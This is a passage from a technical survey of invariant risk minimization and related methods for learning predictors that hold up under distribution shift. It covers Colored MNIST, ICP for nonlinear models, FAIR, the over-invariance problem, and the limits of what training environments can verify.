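IRM came within about six points of the model that never sees color. For extreme outputs, the probability of each label still differed between environments, so IRM was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few such examples to estimate the difference.

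This result fits their conjecture, mentioned earlier, that two environments are enough in problems where no false invariance can hold in both. For Colored MNIST, we can prove that none does. Let P₁₀, P₂₀ and P₉₀ be the joint distributions of images and labels when the color contradicts the label 10%, 20% and 90% of the time. Only the mixture of matching and contradicting colors changes, so

P₉₀ = 8 · P₂₀ − 7 · P₁₀

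For a fixed predictor, the IRM constraint requires the prediction error to average zero at each feature value. This average, multiplied by the probability of that feature value, is linear in the data distribution. If environments differ only in how often color matches the label, the distribution at any rate is a weighted sum of the distributions at 10% and 20%, so a constraint that holds at those two rates also holds at 90% and every other rate. Two training environments are therefore enough for any representation, however flexible. The argument does not apply to the Gaussian example with T, because a Gaussian with a new mean is not a weighted sum of Gaussians with the training means.

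The weaker IRMv1 condition transfers in the same way. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the scale factor is zero in both training environments, it is also zero in the test environment. Because the loss is convex in the scale factor, the test loss then cannot exceed that of a model that always outputs zero, which is equivalent to guessing. This does not prove that the model uses the digits.

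These guarantees depend on satisfying the condition closely. The test gradient is eight times the gradient at 20% minus seven times the gradient at 10%, so gradients of 0.01 at 20% and −0.01 at 10% give a test gradient of 0.15.

### Invariance penalties in deep networks

A large network can also keep the penalty small by fitting the training data closely. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, prove that if the training errors of all environments add up to at most δ, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how quickly the gradient changes with the scale factor. The bound holds because a smooth, nonnegative function cannot be steep where it is close to zero. For squared error with δ = 0.01 and outputs whose mean square is 1, L is 2 and the penalty is at most 0.04, whichever features the network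 uses.

On Colored MNIST, a network can reach such a low error only by memorizing the randomly flipped labels. If it does, both the error and the penalty are close to zero, and the penalty no longer favors digits over color. The argument about mixtures of distributions does not help here, because the network satisfies the constraint only on its training sample.

Yoshida and Slavakis tested several methods with ResNet-18, a standard image network that has far more parameters than these datasets require. Their method, v-IRMv1, squares the gradient for each example before averaging and penalizes differences in this average between environments.

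| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% | 68.1% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% | 58.4% |

In the first two datasets, the test environment changes a correlation between color and label. In PACS and VLCS, the test images come from a new style or source, and the penalties made almost no difference. This fits the theory, since a new style produces inputs that no mixture of the training environments contains.

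Near the end of training on Colored MNIST, IRMv1's penalty was almost zero, but its test accuracy was lower than v-IRMv1's. However, v-IRMv1 penalizes label noise as well as a lack of invariance, because when labels are noisy, individual examples have non-zero gradients even under the correct predictor.

IRM has done well on text when only a small part of the model is trainable. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear classifier on the 768 output features of a fixed pretrained language model (DistilBERT). It tested three kinds of misleading cue on three datasets, with two training environments each. IRM beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points in all nine cases when the cue reversed at test time, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data.

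These tests use two training environments, far fewer than general position requires for 768 features, but they have the same favorable structure as Colored MNIST. In one test, an inserted word agrees with the label 70% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and never in the test environment. The test distribution is 4.5 times the first training distribution minus 3.5 times the second.

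A less artificial test used biographies in which a person's gender usually matched the stereotype for the profession. When this correlation reversed, ERM averaged 43.4% accuracy over ten pairs of professions, and IRM averaged 78.8%. Grunenwald and colleagues caution that they did not test a fully trainable network, which might satisfy the penalty without generalizing.

Results are weaker when the environments come from natural differences in the data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM improved little on ERM at judging the logical relation between two sentences. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that IRM scored below ERM on seven of eight graph datasets, six of them from drug discovery, although the differences were often smaller than the variation between runs.

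One exception is *RMBRec* (2026), which reports that all three invariance penalties it tried, including IRMv1, substantially improved a recommender system, but describes the gradient penalty as difficult to optimize. Zhao calls the IRM penalty "one bias among many" in large networks, and cites benchmark studies in which model selection, data coverage and equal tuning budgets can matter as much as the choice of method.

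### When penalties discard invariant features

A penalty can also remove features that would have worked in every environment. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call this over-invariance. In their definition, a subset of the invariant features is over-invariant if it predicts the label as well as the full set does in training but not in the test environment. In the cow example, a classifier might rely on horns alone and then fail on cows without horns.

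They looked for this effect in a two-layer network with eight invariant and eight misleading features, trained with IRMv1 and with VREx, which penalizes differences in error between environments. The network responded strongly to some invariant features and weakly to others. This is limited evidence against the penalties. The most precise invariant features were enough to determine the label, so a network trained with ERM might neglect the others too, and the experiment did not include one.

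Their results on Colored MNIST are more informative because they include ERM and a test set with the color removed.

| Method | Colored test images | Grayscale test images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.2% | 70.7% |
| IRM | 65.3% | 66.7% |
| VREx | 67.1% | 69.0% |
| Fishr | 69.2% | 70.4% |

On grayscale images, ERM recognized the digits better than IRM did, even though ERM relied on color whenever it was available. This suggests that IRM's penalty made the network lose some information about the digits. Fishr, which compares how gradients vary within each environment, lost almost nothing. As a remedy, *DivIL* proposes adding a training task that encourages the network to keep details that distinguish individual examples, but this raised IRM's grayscale accuracy by only 0.3 points, well within the variation between runs.

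IRM's performance depends on the strength of its penalty, λ. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, usually one name in positive reviews and the other in negative ones. With λ = 10, IRM relied on the names somewhat less than ERM did, and its overall test accuracy was slightly higher (74.5% against 73.9%). With λ = 100, IRM relied on them much less, but its overall accuracy fell to 70.4%. Even on reviews without inserted names, its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for ERM.

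Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain why penalties differ as their strength increases. They study a small model in which the weight on a feature is a product of two trainable numbers. With weight decay μ, the final weight has size

max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ)

Here a is the covariance of the feature with Y, m measures the curvature of the training loss, and γ measures how much the feature's behavior varies between environments. λ₂ is the strength of a penalty that grows with the square of the trainable parameters, and λ₄ is the strength of one that grows with their fourth power. With a = 0.5, μ = 0.1 and m = γ = 1, the weight without a penalty is 0.4. The squared penalty reduces it to exactly zero at λ₂ = 2.4. The fourth-power penalty leaves a weight of 0.12 at λ₄ = 2.4 and does not remove the feature completely at any strength.

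IRMv1 belongs mainly to the second type, but it also has higher-order terms with opposite signs. The theory predicts that as λ increases, the weight on a misleading feature can rise and fall and then drop sharply. Wang, He and Cui observed such irregular paths in the small model, and the main differences between penalties persisted in nonlinear (ReLU) networks.

Small samples made it harder to remove the misleading feature without damaging the stable ones. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, stable features began to lose weight at lower penalty strengths, because chance differences between the samples looked like real differences between environments. Penalties also damaged a stable combination of two features when each feature varied between environments but their variations canceled out. A penalty built from the true pattern of variation preserved the combination, but Wang,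 He and Cui note that finitely many training environments do not determine this pattern without further assumptions.

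## Assumptions under which nonlinear guarantees exist

If a representation can be any function, finitely many training environments usually leave some false invariance, as with the feature T. Guarantees for nonlinear models therefore restrict the representation, the environments, or how latent variables produce the inputs. The calculations in this section are ours unless we credit a paper.

### Testing subsets of observed variables

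ICP extends to nonlinear models without much change because it only chooses among observed variables. Peters and colleagues replace the linear null hypothesis for a subset S with the more general hypothesis that, for any two environments, the distribution of Y given X_S = x is the same at every x where it is defined in both. Equivalently, Y = g(X_S, ε), where g and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment and ε is independent of X_S. The causal parents of Y satisfy this in any SEM, linear or not, if no intervention acts on Y.

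The earlier proof that ICP rarely makes false selections still holds as long as the test rejects the set of Y's parents with probability at most α. Peters and colleagues also describe a version that allows interventions on Y in up to V environments, in which a subset passes if it is invariant across all but V environments.

Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, developed tests for this hypothesis. They treat the environment as a variable E that is neither a direct cause nor an effect of Y, and test whether Y is independent of E given X_S. One of their examples shows why linear tests are not enough:

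X₁ ← E + noise
Y ← X₁ + ½X₁² + ε
X₂ ← ½X₁² − X₁ + Y + η

All the noise terms are Gaussian with variance ½. Substituting the second equation into the third gives X₂ = X₁² + ε + η, so the linear predictor X₁ + ½X₂ has the residual ½(ε − η), which is independent of X₁, X₂ and E. No linear predictor using X₁ alone passes, because the true relationship is curved. Linear ICP therefore returns both variables, even though X₂ is an effect of Y. With a nonlinear test, {X₁} also passes, so the intersection is {X₁}, which is correct.

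However, the guarantee depends on the conditional independence test keeping its error rate at α. Heinze-Deml and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Shah and Peters that no useful test does this without further assumptions, so each test they propose assumes that Y depends on X_S in a reasonably simple way. In their simulations, ICP selected a false parent in slightly under 5% of cases, as intended. But this rate understates the tests' errors, because wrongly rejecting the true parents often leads to an empty output, which contains no false selections. For one target, increasing the sample size from 2,000 to 5,000 made ICP worse at finding the parent. Heinze-Deml and colleagues attribute this to small biases in the fitted regressions, which become statistically significant in larger samples.

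### What nonlinear ICP can miss

The guarantee does not ensure that ICP finds all the parents. Peters and colleagues do not extend their Theorem 2 to nonlinear models in this part of their paper, and the theorem's argument for do-interventions does not carry over. In a linear model, fixing a variable far outside its usual range is very informative, because a regression fitted to other values also makes predictions there. A nonlinear test, however, can compare environments only where their inputs overlap.

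If an intervention fixes X₂ at 10 in the three-variable example with all noise variances equal to 1, a linear test rejects {X₁, X₂} because the mean residual moves from 0 to −5. But X₂ has a standard deviation of about 1.7 in the baseline, so it exceeds 9.5 only about twice in 100 million cases. A nonlinear test has almost no baseline data near X₂ = 10 to compare with the intervention data, so it does not reject the pair.

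Heinze-Deml and colleagues scored how well ICP recovered the parents by dividing the number of variables in both the selected and true sets by the number in at least one of them. The best average score was about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues also applied the method to United Nations data on fertility rates, with nine candidate causes and the continents as environments. Three subsets passed the invariance test at the 10% level. One contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with different social and economic variables. No variable appears in all three, so ICP returned the empty set. But each subset contains one of the two mortality rates, so if the assumptions hold, at least one of these rates is probably a cause. They call a group of variables like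 these two rates a defining set.

When the accepted subsets have an empty intersection, the method can still make predictions by computing an interval from each subset and reporting the union. Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted the change in log fertility rate from 1973 to 2008 for each country on that continent. The table shows how often the true change fell inside the interval.

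| Intended coverage | Nonlinear ICP | Random forest on all variables | Interval based on the average change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 76% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 71% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 61% | 68% |
| 50% | 58% | 32% | 36% |

Only nonlinear ICP reached the intended coverage at every level. Its intervals are wider because they have to cover the predictions of every subset that might be correct.

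### Selecting the most predictive invariant subset

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, also choose among observed variables, but they keep the most predictive invariant subset instead of taking an intersection. Their method, FAIR, extends the least-squares approach of EILLS to neural networks. It trains a predictor g together with one additional network per environment, which looks for patterns in g's errors using only the variables that g uses. If these additional networks are flexible enough, the penalty in each environment is

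½ · E[(g(X) − E[Y | the variables that g uses])²]

This penalty excludes the predictor from the previous section that equals X₁ unless |X₂| reaches 1,000. That predictor uses X₂, although very rarely, so FAIR compares it with the mean of Y given both X₁ and X₂. The predictor's penalty is about 4.5 at s = 10 and 9.5 at s = 20, while the penalty for X₁ alone is zero. The penalty also excludes the counterexample in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* if the latent features are the observed variables.

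Gu and colleagues state exactly how much the environments must differ. Let S* be a set of variables for which the mean of Y given those variables is the same function m* in every training environment. Their Condition 2.2 applies to every subset S of the inputs:

- Suppose the pooled regression of Y on S and S* together differs from m* with positive probability.
- Then there must be two environments in which the mean of Y given X_S differs, on a set of inputs that has positive probability in both.

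If adding a subset of variables to S* would change the prediction, that subset must fail the invariance test by itself. Gu and colleagues call this condition minimal because, if it fails, a second set of variables also looks invariant, and telling which set is right requires more environments. Subsets that merely leave out useful variables are allowed to pass the test, since minimizing the error eliminates them. ICP needs the test to exclude those subsets too, so its requirement is stronger.

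Theorem 2.1 shows that, under this condition and some technical assumptions, including bounded inputs, FAIR recovers m* if the penalty is strong enough. Once the sample is large enough, the error shrinks as fast as if S* were known in advance. For a function whose hardest component is a twice-differentiable function of three variables, the error is proportional to n^(−2/7), up to logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about 11 times as much data. The theorem measures this error on the training distribution, so it gives no bound for inputs that are rare in training. It also assumes that the optimization succeeds, but the practical algorithm uses gradient descent to approximate the choice of variables.

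Knowing the form of m* can reduce the number of environments needed. If m* is linear, FAIR can restrict the predictor to be linear and still check its errors for nonlinear patterns. Gu and colleagues show that one environment can then be enough. Suppose Y is X₁ plus noise and X₂ = Y³. Y is then the cube root of X₂, so a nonlinear function of X₂ can predict the errors of any linear predictor that uses X₂. Checking for nonlinear patterns does not help in the linear Gaussian examples, where every conditional mean is linear.

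### Which interventions make FAIR's answer causal

Condition 2.2 involves only the training environments, so S* need not be the set of parents. Gu and colleagues determine what it is in a nonlinear SEM without hidden confounders, where Y's equation and all the noise distributions stay fixed and interventions act on a set I of inputs. Under a form of faithfulness, their Theorem 3.1 shows that S* consists of:

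- the parents of Y;
- every child of Y (a variable with Y in its equation) that is outside I and has no ancestor that is both in I and a child of Y;
- the other parents of these children.

(The printed formula omits the requirement that the child itself is outside I, but their later results need it.)

If only X₁ changes in the two-feature example, X₂ is a child of Y that no intervention has acted on. S* is therefore {X₁, X₂}, and FAIR returns ½X₁ + ½X₂. This is the wrong predictor if X₂ might change later. But Proposition 3.2 guarantees that the mean of Y given S* stays the same in any new environment whose interventions act only on variables in I. This guarantee applies to nonlinear models and covers new kinds of intervention on X₁, but it does not cover every environment in E_all.

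S* has to be the set of Y's parents for the predictor to be invariant over all environments. Proposition 3.1 shows that it is if the interventions include every child of Y that has no other child of Y among its ancestors. This condition is also necessary unless Y has an uninformative child. For example, if Y affects X₂ and X₃, and X₂ also affects X₃, intervening on X₂ is enough, because a change in X₂'s equation also changes how X₃ is related to Y.

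FAIR requires far fewer interventions than Theorem 2 of Peters and colleagues, which requires one on every input. But like ICP, FAIR assumes that some subset of the inputs is invariant, so its guarantees don't cover photographs.

### When the linear condition is too weak

For more general representations, it matters which definition of invariance a method uses. Kamath and colleagues show this with the two-bit environments described earlier, where X₁, X₂ and Y are each +1 or −1. X₁ differs from Y with a fixed probability α, and X₂ differs from Y with a probability β that varies between environments. As with Colored MNIST, two values of β are enough to determine every predictor that is invariant for all β, under both the full IRM constraint and the linear one behind IRMv1.

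Even so, IRM with the linear constraint can produce a poor predictor. The table compares the methods for α = 0.1, with training environments at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The loss is half the squared error, and reversing both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction.

| Method | Prediction for X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Prediction for X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
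| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, linear constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| IRM, full constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With the linear constraint, IRM relies on X₂ more than ERM does, and it does worse when X₂ becomes misleading. Kamath and colleagues credit the explanation to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM. Let a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. A predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ satisfies the linear constraint when

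w₁² + w₂² − aw₁ + b · w₂(2aw₁ − 1) = 0

For this to hold at two values of b, the term multiplied by b must be zero. One possibility is w₂ = 0, which leaves the null predictor and the correct predictor aX₁. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a), with

w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²))

These two extra solutions exist only if a² is greater than ½, that is, if α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST task has α = 0.25, so it does not have them. When the extra solutions exist, they satisfy the linear constraint for every β, so adding environments cannot remove them. With α = 0.1, IRM returns the same wrong predictor however many training environments there are, as long as β is below 0.28 in all of them.

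The full constraint excludes the extra solutions. They give a different prediction for each of the four combinations of inputs, so to satisfy the constraint, the mean of Y for each combination would have to match across environments. But when both inputs are 1, this mean is 0.95 at β = 0.2 and 0.93 at β = 0.25.

Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with α = 0.1. IRMv1 did about as well as ERM at test time, although it did clearly better than ERM at α = 0.25.

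Even the full constraint does not always identify the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss. In the earlier example by Kamath and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean of Y is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The environments differ in a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3, which affects how often X₂ is zero and how Y depends on the two inputs together. Almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors. The predictor 0.3X₁ has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, and 0.3X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks 0.3X₂. The loss of this predictor rises toward 0.5 as θ approaches 1/3, which is no better than the loss of the null predictor.

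### Environments that vary smoothly

Kamath and colleagues also ask when invariances found at some values of a parameter θ hold at all values. They may not, even when the distribution of the data changes continuously with θ. In their counterexample, α first stays at 0.1 while β rises from 0 to 0.3, and then β stays at 0.3 while α rises toward 1. If the training set includes every environment from the first part, it has infinitely many environments and 0.8X₁ is invariant in all of them, but 0.8X₁ stops being invariant as soon as α changes.

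A stronger assumption excludes such turns. A function is analytic if it equals a power series around every point, and an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Proposition 8 of Kamath and colleagues assumes that:

- X and Y take finitely many values;
- the probability of each combination of values is an analytic function of θ;
- θ ranges over a connected open set.

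Then almost any two environments determine all the predictors that are invariant for every θ under the full constraint. A representation divides the possible inputs into groups, and the mean of Y in each group must match across environments. For any one group, either this mean is the same for every θ, or it matches only for a measure-zero set of pairs of environments. Since there are finitely many groups, these exceptional pairs have measure zero in total.

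The two-bit example has only 15 possible groups. A black-and-white image of 14 × 14 pixels has 2¹⁹⁶ possible values, and therefore about 2^(2¹⁹⁶) possible groups. The proposition covers such images, but with so many groups, some false ones very likely match almost exactly, and finite data cannot rule these out.

For the linear constraint, the proof requires the training environments to fill a set of positive measure, so there must be infinitely many of them. The same is true of both constraints when X can take infinitely many values. Kamath and colleagues leave open whether finitely many environments could be enough in that case.

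For the full constraint, the feature T from the previous section shows that they are not enough in general, because the Gaussian model behind it varies analytically with the mean of Z₂. (The Gaussian model meets the paper's definition of an analytic family for bounded functions, which are all that the proof uses.)

Exact constraints are also sensitive to small errors. Kamath and colleagues took three environments with α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and changed these rates by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling noise. IRM with the exact linear constraint then returned the null predictor.

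### A theorem that assumes the transfer

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023) proves, without assuming an SEM or linear relationships, that IRM minimizes the worst-case error. The paper divides the inputs into X₁ and X₂, which may each contain several variables, and lets E_all contain every distribution in which Y has the same conditional distribution given X₁. Its version of IRM searches over all continuous representations and requires the whole conditional distribution of Y given Φ(X) to match across environments.

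For squared error, Theorem 1 has four conditions:

- (i) The continuous representations that are invariant in training are exactly those that are invariant in all environments.
- (ii) Together, the training environments cover every possible value of X₁.
- (iii) The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- (iv) The conditional distribution of Y given X₁ has a continuous density.

Every solution of the IRM problem then has the lowest possible worst-case error over E_all. For classification with cross-entropy loss, Theorem 2 requires that at least two labels be possible at every value of X₁, instead of the last condition.

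The theorem assumes, as condition (i), that invariance across the training environments carries over to all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu prove only the step from invariance across all environments to low worst-case error. In 2023, they wrote that no sufficient conditions for (i) were known in this setting.

The proof shows that a representation Φ that is invariant over E_all can depend only on X₁. Suppose Φ gives different outputs for two values of X₂, u and v, while X₁ stays the same. E_all contains an environment in which X₂ equals u when Y falls in a certain range and v otherwise, and another in which u and v are swapped. When Φ gives its output for u, Y must be in that range in the first environment and outside it in the second, so Φ is not invariant.

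Condition (i) is stricter than the theorem needs. In the version of the three-variable example where the noise in Y has variance 1, X₁ is Gaussian with mean zero in the baseline and in environments A and B. Given |X₁|, X₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative in all three, so |X₁| is an invariant representation in training. It is not invariant over E_all, because the mean of X₁ can change. Condition (i) therefore fails, even though |X₁| does no harm because it predicts worse than X₁. It would be enough to require that no representation that depends on X₂ is both invariant in training and predicts at least as well as X₁.

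### Recovering latent variables

If the inputs are pixels, a method can first try to recover the latent variables behind them and then choose among those variables. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with iCaRL, a method that builds on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that models inputs as functions of latent variables plus noise.

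In general, the data do not determine these latent variables. Suppose there are two, independent and standard Gaussian. Rotating each point around the origin, by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, produces two new variables with the same joint distribution. No amount of data from this environment can show which pair is correct. But if the first latent variable has variance 4 in another environment, the rotated variables are no longer Gaussian there. Assuming that the latent variables are Gaussian in every environment therefore rules out the rotated pair.

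iCaRL uses this kind of variation. It needs labeled data and must know which environment each example came from. Lu and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- Each latent variable depends on Y, on the environment, or on both.
- The causal graph has no cycles, and there are no hidden confounders.
- The inputs depend only on the latent variables, in the same way in every environment.
- The distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every environment. (Lu and colleagues say that the same mean is enough.)
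- Given Y and the environment, the latent variables follow a distribution from a general exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians. They may depend on one another.

Lu and colleagues prove that the latent variables are then identifiable up to simple transformations and that all direct causes of Y can be found among them. A predictor that uses only these causes is guaranteed to generalize to unseen environments, even though both the representation and the final rule are nonlinear. This result is closer to the general-position theorem's guarantee for linear models than a guarantee about subsets of pixels would be, but it depends on a model of how the inputs arise. With finite data, the recovered latent variables are also reliable only for inputs similar to the training inputs.

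The false feature T is less of a threat to this approach. Once the method has recovered Z₂, it can detect that Z₂'s relationship with the label changes across environments and discard Z₂ along with every function of it.

Other researchers identify the latent variables by using interventions on them. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) cites work by Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues on latent variables that have linear causal relations but produce the inputs through a general nonlinear function. Recovering the latent variables does not guarantee good predictions of Y, because a method must also determine which of them have a stable relationship with Y and compute those from inputs in a new environment.

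### What training data can check

Training data cannot establish that an invariance holds in all environments. Consider two models that share the same X₁:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Y | X₁ + noise with variance 1 | ½X₁ + ½X₂ + noise with variance ½ |
| X₂ | Y + noise with variance 1 | X₁ + noise with variance 2 |

With Gaussian noise, both models give the same joint distribution of X₁, X₂ and Y, whatever the distribution of X₁. If the training environments differ only in X₁, even unlimited data cannot distinguish the models. But if a later intervention fixes X₂, the correct predictor is X₁ in Model 1 and ½X₁ + ½X₂ in Model 2.

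Some of the assumptions behind the nonlinear results do have consequences that we can test:

| Assumption | What training data can show |
|---|---|
| Some subset of the observed variables is invariant | If a valid test rejects every subset, the assumption is false. If a subset passes, it may still fail in a new environment. |
| The environments overlap | We can compare their inputs directly. |
| The environments single out one most predictive invariant subset (Condition 2.2) | With enough data, we can list the subsets that pass and see whether one of them makes the others redundant. It may still contain an effect of Y. |
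| The distribution is an analytic function of a parameter | Finitely many environments cannot confirm this, because both analytic and non-analytic curves pass through them. |
| Training covers every value of the invariant variables | We can look for gaps if we observe these variables, but a finite sample always leaves some. |
| The latent variables follow the assumed family | A poor fit counts against the model. A good fit does not show that the same model applies in new environments. |

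Holding out whole environments, as Heinze-Deml and colleagues did with continents, tests transfer more directly, but only for the kinds of change already in the data. If only X₁ varies between the available environments, ½X₁ + ½X₂ will pass every such test, whichever of the two models is true.
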